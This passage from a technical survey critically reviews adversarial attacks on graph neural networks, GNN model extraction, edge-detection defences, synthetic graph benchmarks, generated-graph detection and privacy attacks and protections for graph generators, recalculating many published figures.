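*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) injects fake nodes without a GAN. It uses Q-learning, which estimates how much each possible action will contribute to the final reward. The program picks a fake node, then another node to connect it to, then a false category for the fake node. With 27 fake nodes on Cora, making these choices one at a time leaves 2,769 options to consider, compared with about 517,000 combinations if they were made together. The attack limits the number of new edges but has no discriminator to make the nodes look real.

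### Two discriminators: AGA-GAN and GraphAttacker

AGA-GAN changes the edges and features of existing nodes. The paper calls it the first attack on graphs to use a GAN, although Greedy-GAN came two years earlier. *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the same design from node classification to link prediction and graph classification.

To attack a node, both methods first extract its neighbourhood, usually everything within three steps, and add some randomly chosen nodes from other categories. The generator is a GCN that turns this small network into a table of edge probabilities. Rounding these to 0 or 1 gives the altered neighbourhood, which replaces the original one. Two discriminators guide the generator:

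- The similarity discriminator tries to tell the altered neighbourhood from the original.
- The attack discriminator is a classifier like the one under attack. The generator learns to make it misclassify the target.

NetGAN's discriminator is trained on millions of real walks, but the similarity discriminator has only one real example, the original neighbourhood. It can therefore push the generator to make small changes, but it has little information about what makes a neighbourhood realistic in general.

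Both methods generate 20 altered networks for each target, and the attack counts as successful if any of them works. AGA-GAN could change up to 20 edges per target. Against a GCN, it succeeded for 138 of 140 targets on Cora, 119 of 120 on Citeseer and 37 of 40 on a network of political blogs. Against classifiers that used LINE embeddings of Cora, it succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Nettack, an older method that picks changes greedily, at 96.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues report both figures in their table but write that AGA-GAN outperformed every other method in all cases.

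GraphAttacker's basic limit is very loose. It may change up to 5 per cent of the network's edges, or 271 on Cora, to fool the classifier about one node, though in practice it changed far fewer. The table gives its success rate against a GCN and the average number of edges changed. IG-JSMA uses the classifier's gradients to choose changes and involves no GAN.

| Network | Average degree | GraphAttacker, success | GraphAttacker, edges changed | IG-JSMA, success | IG-JSMA, edges changed | Nettack, success |
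|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.0 | 98.4% | 6.1 | 97.6% | 4.8 | 91.0% |
| Citeseer | 2.9 | 98.5% | 5.7 | 97.2% | 3.9 | 86.0% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 98.6% | 6.4 | 98.3% | 5.2 | 82.1% |
| Political blogs | 25.6 | 90.0% | 8.6 | 89.1% | 6.4 | 83.0% |

GraphAttacker's lead over IG-JSMA is smaller than its own margin of error on every network, and GraphAttacker changes more edges. On the three citation networks, it changes more edges at the target than the average paper has. When Chen and colleagues also required the attack to preserve the degree distribution and the average similarity between the target and its neighbours, its success rate fell to 78 per cent on Cora, 81 on Citeseer, 66 on PubMed and 51 on the blog network.

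These results provide little support for the GAN itself. An ordinary GAN, trained only to imitate the original, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time even with very many changes. More training against the similarity discriminator reduced both the number of changes and the success rate, while more training against the attack discriminator raised the success rate. The randomly chosen nodes from other categories were also crucial, since without them success fell to between 65 and 68 per cent on all four networks.

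GraphAttacker may require more access to the target model than Chen and colleagues suggest. They say it needs only the confidence that a trained model assigns to each category, but their algorithm updates the generator by following the gradient of those confidences, which requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the gradient from many extra queries.

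Link prediction was harder to attack. GraphAttacker targeted a graph autoencoder, a close relative of VGAE, and succeeded for 56 to 69 per cent of edges on four networks. A gradient method called IGA succeeded for 56 to 70 per cent and changed fewer edges. On a Facebook network, GraphAttacker changed an average of 211 edges to hide or create one.

In graph classification, the target model assigns whole graphs, such as molecules, to categories. Changing both edges and features fooled it for 84 to 98 per cent of graphs across six datasets. However, the attack's limits let it change some graphs beyond recognition. Molecules in the NCI1 dataset have 32 bonds on average, and the attack on structure alone made an average of 79 changes. With so few bonds to remove, most of these changes must have been additions, and no rule of chemistry limited them. After so many changes, assigning a graph to a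 new category is not necessarily a mistake.

### Copying a model with generated graphs

A model extraction attack tries to copy a model by training another model on its outputs. For example, an attacker could send accounts and transfers to a bank's online fraud detector and train a copy on which accounts it flags. Earlier extraction attacks on GNNs used some of the real training data, which a bank would normally keep private. In *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024) use generated graphs instead. Their method, StealGNN, assumes that the attacker does not know the victim model's weights or design and receives only the predicted category of each node, without confidence scores.

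The generator turns a noise vector into a graph, usually with 250 nodes. The attacker sends this graph to the victim *M*<sub>V</sub> and to the copy *M*<sub>S</sub>, and trains the two sides in turn:

$$\min_{M_S}\,\max_{M_G}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\text{difference}\big(M_V(M_G(z)),\,M_S(M_G(z))\big)\big]$$

The copy learns to match the victim's outputs, while the generator *M*<sub>G</sub> learns to produce graphs on which the two models' outputs differ. This resembles GAN training, but the generator has no real graphs to imitate, and its objective does not reward realistic output.

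The generator needs a gradient, but the attacker cannot calculate one through the victim. Zhuang and colleagues test three solutions. Type I changes the graph slightly in random directions and estimates the gradient from the victim's outputs. Type II uses only the gradient of the attacker's copy of the victim. Type III trains two copies and rewards the generator for graphs on which their predictions differ.

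Type I has the same difficulty as hard choices in GANs, because a small change to a graph usually doesn't change the victim's answer. The paper softens each answer by moving a little probability from the chosen category to the others, but the softened answer still changes only when the category does. This may be why Type I does about as well as Type II, despite its additional queries.

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN copied from another GCN, using Type III. Amazon Computers is a network of 13,381 products, and OGB-Arxiv is a network of 169,343 papers.

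| Source of the queries | Cora | PubMed | Amazon Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 80.6% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 66.8% |
| Real training data | 81.1% | 77.1% | 79.5% | 63.5% |
| Untrained generator | 69.8% | 62.8% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Trained generator, no edges between nodes | 80.8% | 76.4% | 70.1% | 62.1% |
| Trained generator, learned edges | 81.3% | 76.9% | 70.2% | 62.9% |

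On three of the four networks, generated graphs worked almost as well as the real data. With learned edges, the copied models' predictions matched the victim's for 81 to 95 per cent of nodes. The attack also worked for link prediction, where the copied GCN was within a point of the victim on Cora and PubMed and about five points below it on Amazon Computers.

In the table, graphs with no edges between nodes do nearly as well as graphs with learned edges, which is evidence against Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that diverse graph structures are important for the attack. A likely reason is that a GCN's averaging step has no weights to learn. If the copy learns from 250 isolated nodes how the victim processes features, it can average over neighbours in the same way when it later receives a real network. Edges helped more on Amazon Computers when the victim was a graph attention network (GAT),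 which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Learned edges then raised the accuracy of the Type I copy from 65.7 to 71.1 per cent.

The budget is 100 queries. Each query returns categories for up to 250 nodes, so the attacker can collect up to 25,000 categories, while the victim for Cora learned from only 140 labelled papers. The paper also describes a single query as covering two updates of the generator and five of the copy, so the victim may have received more than 100 graphs. Few online services would let a customer submit whole graphs with arbitrary features. The generated features range from −1 to 1, whereas the features of a Cora paper are all 0 or 1, so a service that checked its inputs could reject these graphs.

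### Small networks and well-informed attackers

Citation networks make attacks look easier than they would be in networks with more edges per node. Wang and colleagues report accuracy by the target's degree for one run on Citeseer, and their percentages are consistent with groups of 81, 12, 6 and 1 papers.

| Degree of target | No attack | Greedy | Greedy-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 78% | 4% | 4% |
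| 6 to 10 | 83% | 25% | 25% |
| 11 to 20 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| More than 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few fake neighbours can outweigh a paper's two or three real ones, but they have less effect on an average over 20 neighbours. Most papers in Citeseer have five neighbours or fewer, so the overall result mostly reflects the easiest targets. The groups of papers with more neighbours are too small to show how quickly the attack weakens as the number of neighbours grows.

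Size alone does not protect a network from attack. Wang and colleagues also attacked a network of 232,965 Reddit posts, classified by GraphSAGE, a GNN that uses only a sample of each node's neighbours. Fake nodes reduced accuracy on single targets from 98 to 7 per cent, while changes to existing edges reduced it only to 95 per cent. Reddit's features can take any numerical value, which gives the attacker more freedom than the 0s and 1s of a citation network. Wang and colleagues did not test whether these fake nodes looked like real posts.

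Experiments that give the attacker access to the trained model test the worst case, which is useful to a defender who can't be sure what an attacker knows. They do not show how often a real attacker would succeed. GraphAttacker provides some evidence about attackers with less knowledge, because it also succeeded against classifiers based on DeepWalk and LINE embeddings, with success rates of 96 and 97 per cent on Cora, although the attacker still had the whole network.

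The rules for creating edges matter too. A new paper can cite any older paper, but a fake account can't become somebody's friend without that person's consent. Sun and colleagues assume in their Facebook example that the attacker persuades real members to link to the fake profiles. None of the injection experiments on citation networks includes the chance that a person refuses a link.

### Defences

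In the literature on defences, "adversarial training" means retraining a model on attacked examples with the correct labels, not training a GAN. Chen and colleagues tested it alongside GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and robust training, which increases the number of nodes whose classification provably stays the same under small changes. The table gives attack success rates on Cora for GraphAttacker with a mixture of strategies (first column) and for the version that preserves the similarity between neighbours (second column).

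| Defence | GraphAttacker, mixed | GraphAttacker, similarity preserved | Nettack | IG-JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 78% | 91% | 98% |
| Adversarial training | 66% | 54% | 37% | 33% |
| GNNGuard | 54% | 68% | 29% | 25% |
| Robust training | 66% | 42% | 61% | 69% |

Adversarial training was a much better defence against Nettack and IG-JSMA than against GraphAttacker. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of GraphAttacker's changes, since a model retrained on one kind of change may not recognise another. This is the paper's best evidence for using a generator, because IG-JSMA matched GraphAttacker when there was no defence.

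The test favored the defender, who retrained the model on ten attacked examples for each node that the attacker would later target. A real defender would not know the targets in advance. The results also omit the retrained model's accuracy on unattacked nodes, so whether retraining reduced it is unknown.

Generators can also help the defender. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, use one to find false edges between existing nodes. They considered existing graph generators, including NetGAN, unsuitable because most aim for varied output, whereas a detector needs to know which edges are typical. Their generator is not a GAN. It starts with no edges and adds them one at a time. At each step, a GCN calculates a vector θ for every node from the edges so far, and the probability that the next edge joins *u* and *v* is

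$$P(u,v) = \frac{\exp(\theta_u^T W \theta_v)}{\sum_{(a,b)\notin E_t} \exp(\theta_a^T W \theta_b)}$$

where *W* is a learned matrix and *E*<sub>t</sub> is the set of edges already present. EDoG treats an existing edge as suspicious if the generator rarely considers it likely.

A generator trained on an attacked network could learn the false edges too. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by training on the small neighbourhood around each node. When an attacker has added only one edge, over 99 per cent of these neighbourhoods don't contain it. One version of the generator also leaves out the half of the edges that a simpler link predictor ranks as most suspicious.

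This works less well when an attacker adds many edges to the same node. One citation to an unrelated subject stands out, but several to the same subject make each other look plausible. EDoG therefore adds a third detector, which checks nodes with many edges for unusual mixtures of categories among their neighbours.

The table gives the AUC for finding false edges, averaged over Cora, Citeseer and a company's private network of transaction rules. The Katz index is an old formula that counts the walks between two nodes, giving more weight to short ones.

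| Attack | EDoG | Katz index |
|---|---|---|
| One false edge | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Several edges at the target | 0.755 | 0.621 |
| Several edges elsewhere | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Up to 5% more edges across the network | 0.728 | 0.696 |

According to its abstract, EDoG achieves an AUC above 0.8 against four attacks, but it does so against only two of them. Its advantage over the Katz index is substantial only when the attacker adds several edges at the target. Even at its best AUC, 0.861, about 14 per cent of the real edges look more suspicious than the false one, so on a network the size of Cora a human investigator would have to check roughly 750 real edges before reaching it.

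Xu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew how the detector worked and avoided the edges it was most likely to flag. On Cora, this reduced the success rate of the single-edge attack from 48 to 7 per cent, so the detector limits an attacker even when it misses some false edges. They tried only one such strategy, and another might succeed more often. They did not test node injection. Every edge of an injected node is false, so these edges could make each other look plausible, as several false edges at one target can.

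## Substitution tests: synthetic networks in place of real ones

A bank might want outside researchers to improve its fraud detector without seeing its customers' transfers, so it could give them a synthetic network instead. For this to work, graph learners should perform on the synthetic network much as they would on the real one, and the synthetic network should not reveal who paid whom. A drug company that buys a database of molecules may instead want to know whether it can tell synthetic molecules from real ones. Most studies of these questions use other generators. A few include NetGAN, but GraphGAN generates no networks to test.

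### What NetGAN's output lacks

A GNN that classifies nodes needs edges, node features and category labels for some of the nodes. NetGAN supplies only the edges. Its nodes keep their original numbers, so a user working with a citation network such as Cora-ML could give each node the words and subject of the original paper with the same number. That would be harmless because Cora-ML is public, but a bank that did the same would publish its customers' real data alongside partly synthetic transfers.

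The difficulty is smaller when the categories belong to whole networks, because a generated network can take the category of the network it imitates. In *Secure Deep Graph Generation with Link Differential Privacy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues used several models to imitate 72 co-author networks from DBLP and 1,500 co-star networks from the film database IMDB. They measured how accurately GIN, a GNN, could classify the generated networks.

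| Source of the networks | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 35.8% | 51.6% |
| NetGAN | 34.7% | 43.5% |
| GraphRNN | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| VGAE | 30.3% | 47.0% |
| VGAE with a discriminator | 33.7% | 48.0% |

NetGAN's lead on DBLP means little, because a single network accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the score on that dataset. On IMDB, using NetGAN's networks lowered the classifier's score by eight points. The test also involves only one GNN, so it cannot show whether several GNNs would rank in the same order on NetGAN's networks as on the originals.

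### Imitating what a GNN sees

Ranking is the main criterion for Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Generative Model for Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*. Their generator, the Computation Graph Transformer (CGT), produces features and categories as well as edges. It relies on the fact that a GNN with two layers uses only the nodes within two steps of the one it is classifying, and on large networks it often samples just a few of those. CGT imitates these small samples and never builds a whole network:

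1. For every node, it samples a tree of fixed shape. With two neighbours per node and two steps, each tree has seven places. CGT fills an empty place with a blank node, and if two nodes in the tree share a neighbour, it puts a copy under each.
2. It groups nodes with similar features into clusters of at least *k* nodes, usually 30, and replaces each node with its cluster's number. Every tree becomes a short sequence of numbers.
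3. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models, learns to predict each number from the root's category and the nodes between the root and that place.
4. CGT converts newly generated sequences back into trees and gives each node the average features of its cluster.

Yoon and colleagues tested nine GNNs on seven citation, co-purchase and co-authorship networks and compared CGT with five baseline generators. The rank correlation between the GNNs' accuracies on real and synthetic data was up to 1.03 higher for CGT than for a baseline, so at least one baseline's correlation was negative. The baselines were weak, since three were designed for molecules and a fourth, GraphVAE, never converged. Some baselines produced the same category for every node, so every GNN scored 0 or 100 per cent.

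The nine GNNs ranked in nearly the same order on CGT's synthetic version of Cora as on the original. GCN's accuracy fell from 0.86 on the original to 0.76 on the synthetic data, and GraphSAGE's fell from 0.75 to 0.50, while AS-GCN scored about 0.12 on both. PPNP changed rank the most, from fourth on the original to first on the synthetic data.

Those gaps between models are large, but smaller gaps often disappeared, as in a test on PubMed where Yoon and colleagues added random edges to the original network before imitating it. The table gives the accuracy of four GNNs.

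| Random edges added per node | Data | GCN | SGC | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Synthetic | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Original | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| | Synthetic | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Original | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| | Synthetic | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The correlation across all twelve pairs is 0.82, mainly because added edges reduce every model's accuracy on both versions. But with four added edges per node, GIN is the best of the four models on the original data and the worst on the synthetic data, and the rank correlation among the four is −0.63. The synthetic version would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a GNN for that network. Much of the reversal comes from the clustering in step 2. Replacing the features with cluster averages by itself lowers GIN's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.70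 and raises GAT's from 0.65 to 0.74.

The published results for Amazon Computers with added edges are identical to PubMed's, including the standard deviations. This is presumably a copying mistake, so the test covers one fewer network than it appears to.

In another test, a GCN trained on synthetic Cora classified real Cora papers with an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.86 after training on the real data. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with 0.14 and 0.09 for GCNs trained on Citeseer and PubMed, but those networks cover different subjects, so a GCN trained on them could hardly do better than guess among Cora's seven subjects. In their privacy experiments, a GCN scored 0.73 on Cora using the real features with every edge deleted. This is a stronger baseline, and training on the synthetic trees beat it by only about four points.

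CGT handles much larger networks than NetGAN. It took 14.7 hours on four GPUs to imitate a network of 2.4 million products. The synthetic data were slightly easier to classify than the original, and again the differences between models shrank, with GCN's lead over SGC falling from 12 points to 5.

The output suits GNNs that work on sampled neighbourhoods, but it is of no use for other purposes, such as finding communities or measuring path lengths, because the network exists only as separate trees.

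### Many artificial networks instead of one copy

Even a perfect copy of Cora would not test a graph learner on a different kind of network. In *Synthetic Graph Generation to Benchmark Graph Learning*, Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers test graph learners on about ten datasets, many of them similar citation networks, which may create an "illusion of progress". They propose generating networks from a degree-corrected block model and adding node features, so that an experimenter can change one property and hold the rest fixed.

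One experiment gradually weakened the communities in a network of 1,000 nodes without changing the features. A clustering method called DMoN still found the groups when the edges were almost random, because it could also use the features. Deep Graph Infomax, which also combines edges and features, never did better than the more informative of the two would have done alone. A dataset such as Cora could not have shown this, because its communities and features are fixed.

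Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues (2022) extended the idea in *GraphWorld*. Their system picks the block model's settings at random from wide ranges, generates a network, and trains and tests a set of GNNs on it. They repeated this for more than a million datasets for each of three tasks (node classification, link prediction and predicting a property of a whole graph). On 50,000 node-classification datasets, the relative performance of GCN and two other GNNs changed sharply with the structure of the network. Cora and the other standard datasets lie in a region where the ranking stays the same. A faithful copy of Cora would lie there too, so CGT could not have revealed these changes.

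GraphWorld also avoids the privacy problem, since its networks are not modeled on anyone's data, but none of them is guaranteed to resemble the bank's network. The block model also tends to make too few triangles, as it did on Cora-ML.

The choice of artificial model also affects the results. Yasir, Palowitch and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Effects of Degree Distribution and Homophily in Graph Learning Models*, added two more generators, CABAM and LFR, to GraphWorld. In CABAM, new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. In LFR, both degrees and community sizes follow heavy-tailed distributions. They generated 100,000 networks with each of the three generators and tested eleven GNNs.

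Six of the GNNs, including GCN, GIN and GAT, performed differently depending on which model generated the networks, even when the networks were alike in the property being compared. The other five, including GraphSAGE and APPNP, performed much the same with all three generators. These five did better when most edges joined nodes of different categories, but lost more accuracy when the features were uninformative. Yasir and colleagues infer that these five rely more on features and less on local structure. They sorted the GNNs by comparing performance curves, so the boundary between the two groups is approximate. Still, a benchmark built on a single generator could favour some GNNs for reasons that have little to do with real networks.

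### Replacing a noisy network with a cleaner one

A generated network might also be more useful than the original if the original contains errors. Jiang (2022) used NetGAN and CELL for this purpose in the doctoral thesis *Study of deep neural networks on graph data in a generative learning regime*. The original network, built from the literature on COVID-19, was a knowledge graph, or network of facts, about genes, drugs and diseases. It joined two items if they appeared in the same paper. Many such edges are false, since a paper can mention a drug and a disease without finding a connection between them.

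The method treats an edge as suspect if the models give it a low link-prediction score. With only a tenth of the data for training, the AUC was above 0.8 on synthetic data and above 0.7 on the real knowledge graph.

At an AUC of 0.7, the scores could help a person decide what to check first but could not clean the network on their own. The AUC also depends on which edges count as true. If the test edges are co-occurrences, a high AUC shows that the models predict which items appear together, not which are biologically related. The thesis also includes an attack that uses adversarially generated fake nodes, but presents it as a separate method.

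### Recognising a synthetic network

*Generated Graph Detection*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), tests whether a classifier can tell real networks from generated ones. It uses seven collections of small networks, including molecules, collaborations and social networks, with average sizes from 10 to 114 nodes. The eight generators include the Erdős–Rényi model, VGAE, GraphVAE, GraphRNN and GRAN, but not NetGAN or GraphGAN.

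Ma and colleagues made the task harder by keeping only the 20% of generated networks that most resembled real ones in six statistics, such as density and clustering. They compared three GNN-based detectors. The end-to-end detector learns directly from labelled examples. The contrastive detector first learns to represent slightly altered copies of a network in similar ways, then learns to separate real networks from generated ones. The metric detector learns to predict whether two networks belong to the same class. A fourth detector uses only the six statistics.

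The table gives the detectors' accuracy when half of the test networks are synthetic, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The first two rows mix all seven collections. In the last two rows, the test networks come from two collections that were not used in training.

| Generators in the test | Collections in the test | Statistics only | End-to-end | Contrastive | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
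| Seen | Seen | 65% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Unseen | Seen | 62% | 78% | 82% | 79% |
| Seen | Unseen | 60% | 82% | 85% | 78% |
| Unseen | Unseen | 65% | 76% | 83% | 74% |

On single collections with familiar generators, the best detector was right between 84 and 98 per cent of the time. The statistics-only detector scored low partly because the selection had removed the networks it would have caught most easily. The selection also makes the other scores more impressive, because the GNNs found differences that the six statistics had missed. A generated network can therefore match the usual statistics and still be recognisable.

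Generators also seem to leave distinctive traces in the networks they produce. In a further test, the metric detector predicted whether two networks came from the same generator, using generators not used in its training. Its accuracy was between 75 and 95 per cent on single collections but only 64 per cent on the mixture.

An accuracy of 83 per cent would be less useful where synthetic networks are rare. Suppose one molecule in 100 is synthetic and the detector correctly classifies 83 per cent of each kind. About 95 per cent of the molecules it flagged as synthetic would be real.

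Ma and colleagues expect their approach to keep working for some time, but none of their eight generators is a diffusion model. Krimmel and colleagues' classifier almost always recognised networks made by GRAN but was considerably less reliable on those made by the newer DiGress and AutoGraph, so detection has probably become harder.

The closest evidence for NetGAN is the early study by Mostofi and Aliakbary, in which copying may explain why the classifier did poorly. A synthetic network that is hard to recognise may therefore also reveal much of the original.

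### What a generated copy of Cora-ML reveals

Suppose somebody publishes a NetGAN version of Cora-ML and keeps the original node numbers. Bojchevski and colleagues report their closest imitation at 52 per cent edge overlap, so about 4,150 of the 7,981 published edges would be real. A reader who picks any published edge can therefore be 52 per cent sure that the citation exists. That is about 260 times the probability for a random pair of papers, which is 7,981 divided by 3.9 million, or 0.002. A missing edge is less informative, since it only lowers the probability from 0.002 to 0.001.

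Citations are public, but the same calculation applies to payments or to contacts between patients. People with few contacts may be the most exposed, because NetGAN gives every node at least one edge. If the walks from a person with a single contact lead only to that contact, the real edge will appear in every network NetGAN generates.

Publishing several synthetic networks reveals much more about the real network than publishing one. Suppose each real edge has a 52 per cent chance of appearing in each synthetic network, and the false edges are spread evenly over all other pairs of nodes. Across five published networks, about 6,700 real edges would appear at least twice, compared with about 37 false ones, so a reader could recover 84 per cent of Cora-ML's edges almost without error. The real attack would make more mistakes, because NetGAN favours plausible pairs when it generates false edges.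 Still, a target for the input overlap works well as a stopping rule but does not limit what a reader can learn from repeated releases.

Removing the node numbers only partly protects privacy. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank that publishes an anonymous network of its customers, and an employee of another financial company who has a network of many of the same people. If customer A is the only one with five connections and one triangle, and B the only one with two connections and one triangle, the employee can find both in the bank's network and see that they do business with each other.

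### Differential privacy for edges

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever else they know. In the version for edges, a randomised program *M* that turns a network into some output is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two networks *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> that differ by one edge and any set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(G_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G_2) \in S] + \delta$$

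The output must be almost as likely without the edge as with it. The small number δ allows for rare failures. If δ is ignored, seeing the output can multiply the odds that an edge exists by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The table applies this bound to a pair of Cora-ML papers whose initial probability of having an edge is 0.002.

| ε | Largest multiplication of the odds | Highest probability after publication |
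|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.98 |

In the NetGAN example, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.52, which multiplies the odds by about 535. A differentially private program could allow a change this large only if ε were at least 6.3, so a guarantee with ε = 10 permits a worse leak than NetGAN's.

Yang and colleagues built DPGGAN to satisfy this definition. It starts from VGAE, whose encoder turns a network into node vectors and whose decoder turns vectors back into edges. A discriminator then compares the generated network with the real one as a whole. To protect the edges, DPGGAN adds noise to the decoder's training. At each step, it takes the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> for each of the *B* sampled nodes, shortens any that are longer than a limit *C*, and trains the decoder with

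$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert_2 / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The limit prevents any node from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so training stops when the total reaches the chosen ε. The owner then publishes only the decoder or networks drawn from it.

The next table shows the cost in accuracy. For each statistic, it gives the average absolute difference between a generated network and its original.

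| Model | Largest component, DBLP | Triangles, DBLP | Path length, DBLP | Triangles, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the originals | 107.5 | 59.9 | 3.69 | 305.9 |
| NetGAN, no privacy | 9.7 | 39.9 | 0.19 | 27.5 |
| DPGGAN's design, no privacy | 7.2 | 56.3 | 0.13 | 21.7 |
| DPGGAN, ε = 10 | 9.2 | 64.8 | 0.20 | 22.9 |
| DPGGAN, ε = 1 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 0.26 | 23.8 |
| DPGGAN, ε = 0.1 | 24.6 | 77.4 | 0.27 | 24.9 |

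Yang and colleagues call the private results highly competitive with NetGAN and GraphRNN. That is fair for IMDB, where DPGGAN's triangle counts are closer to the real ones than NetGAN's, even at ε = 0.1. On DBLP, however, every private version had a larger average error in triangle count than the 59.9 that a network with no triangles would have.

DPGGAN's real protection may also be weaker than its stated ε. The usual privacy argument for adding noise to gradients relies on each private record affecting only one clipped gradient. In DPGGAN, an edge affects the gradients of the nodes at both its ends, and its influence can reach other nodes through the encoder and the discriminator, which train without noise.

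Under the published settings, each batch contains 1 per cent of a network's nodes, which is less than one person for an average IMDB network of 13 people. At ε = 0.1, the settings allow about 54 training steps, too few to meet the condition under which the privacy theorem holds.

To test privacy in practice, Yang and colleagues hid a fifth of the edges, trained the models on the rest, and matched generated nodes to original ones by degree. They then tried to predict the hidden edges from the generated networks. Accuracy was 13 to 17 per cent lower with DPGGAN's networks than with the originals on DBLP, and 27 to 29 per cent lower on IMDB.

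This is weak evidence of privacy. Differential privacy protects the edges used in training, but the test concerns edges that the model never saw. Matching by degree is also a crude attack. Many nodes have the same degree, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from bad matches. Changing ε by a factor of 100 also made little difference to the results, which supports the same conclusion.

CGT's clusters provide *k*-anonymity, a simpler form of protection that hides each node among at least *k* − 1 others. On Cora, GCN's accuracy was 0.75 with *k* = 100, 0.52 with *k* = 500 and 0.12 with *k* = 1,000. The last result is unsurprising, since Cora's 2,708 papers can form at most two clusters of that size.

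Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would need stronger guarantees, but their attempts to add differential privacy worked poorly. Protecting only the features, with ε = 1, reduced GCN's accuracy to 0.53. When they also tried to protect each node's connections by adding noise to the transformer's gradients, accuracy was 0.13 at ε = 1,000,000 and rose to 0.64 only at ε = 1 billion. They describe ε values between 0.1 and 5 as reasonable. These results do not contradict those for DPGGAN, because Yoon and colleagues' definition of privacy requires hiding a whole node, which is harder than hiding one edge.

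### Inference attacks on diffusion models

In January 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues, a different group from those behind GraphGAN and Greedy-GAN, published *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*. The paper tests what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs without access to its weights. The targets were three diffusion models, DiGress, EDP-GNN and GDSS, each trained on six datasets of molecules, proteins, citations and film collaborations.

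The reconstruction attack is meant to recover training networks. The attacker generates 1,000 networks, matches each network's nodes with those of the network most like it, and selects the most similar tenth of the pairs. For each pair, the attacker keeps only the edges that appear in both networks. The reasoning is the same as in the example of repeated Cora-ML releases, except that the attacker first has to work out which nodes correspond. With NetGAN, the attacker could skip this step, because NetGAN keeps the node numbers.

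On average, the reconstructions matched the closest training network with an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.99. The attack recovered up to 22 per cent of a training collection exactly, and between 3 and 11 per cent when the target was DiGress. The paper's introduction gives 36 per cent, but in its results that is the share of training networks recovered with an F1 above 0.75.

These scores may overstate how much the models memorised. The evaluation compares each reconstruction with every training network and keeps the best match, which an attacker could not do. Small networks of actors or atoms also often have the same structure, so a model could produce an exact match without having seen that network. Comparing the reconstructions with networks left out of training would show how often this happens.

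The property attack estimates averages for the training data, such as density, by calculating them for the generated networks. Wang and colleagues report errors below 7.5 per cent for the average degree and 18.8 per cent for density, but their figures imply errors of up to 13 and 37 per cent. Most of the estimates were still close, which is hardly a defect in the models, because a generator is supposed to reproduce such averages, and doing so counts as success in the comparisons of NetGAN with Cora-ML. An owner who regards the averages as secret cannot publish a faithful synthetic network without revealing them. Differential privacy for edges would not help, since it hides individual edges and is designed to leave overall patterns visible.

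The membership attack tests whether a particular network was in the model's training data. The attacker gives the model the network as a starting point and gets back 100 generated networks, which tend to be more alike if the model was trained on that network. A classifier that used this similarity had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.999 and often did better than attacks that needed the model's weights. When the classifier was trained on a different collection of networks, its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.90.

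The highest scores assume an attacker who already knows the correct answer for half of the training networks. The attack also needs a service that accepts a network as input, so it would not work against an owner who published only a fixed set of synthetic networks. For NetGAN, the relevant secret is whether each edge is real, not whether a whole network was used for training, because there is only one training network and everybody knows which one it is.

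Wang and colleagues propose two defences, one that alters the training networks and one that alters the generated networks. Both use a GNN to estimate how much each edge and each missing edge matters for classifying nodes, then flip the least important ones. In tests of EDP-GNN on a collection of film collaborations, flips equal to 10 per cent of the edges in the generated networks reduced the AUC of the two versions of the membership attack from 0.98 and 0.995 to about 0.6 and 0.53. When the defences were strong enough to make the reconstruction and membership attacks ineffective, a classifier's AUC on the generated networks fell by less than 0.05. Adding noise to the gradients or flipping edges at random reduced the classifier's AUC more for the same protection.

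Such a steep fall after so small a change suggests that the attack is fragile, but the altered network may still contain the information. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a new classifier on altered networks. Flipping edges doesn't guarantee protection against such an attacker, whereas differential privacy, when its conditions hold, protects even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.
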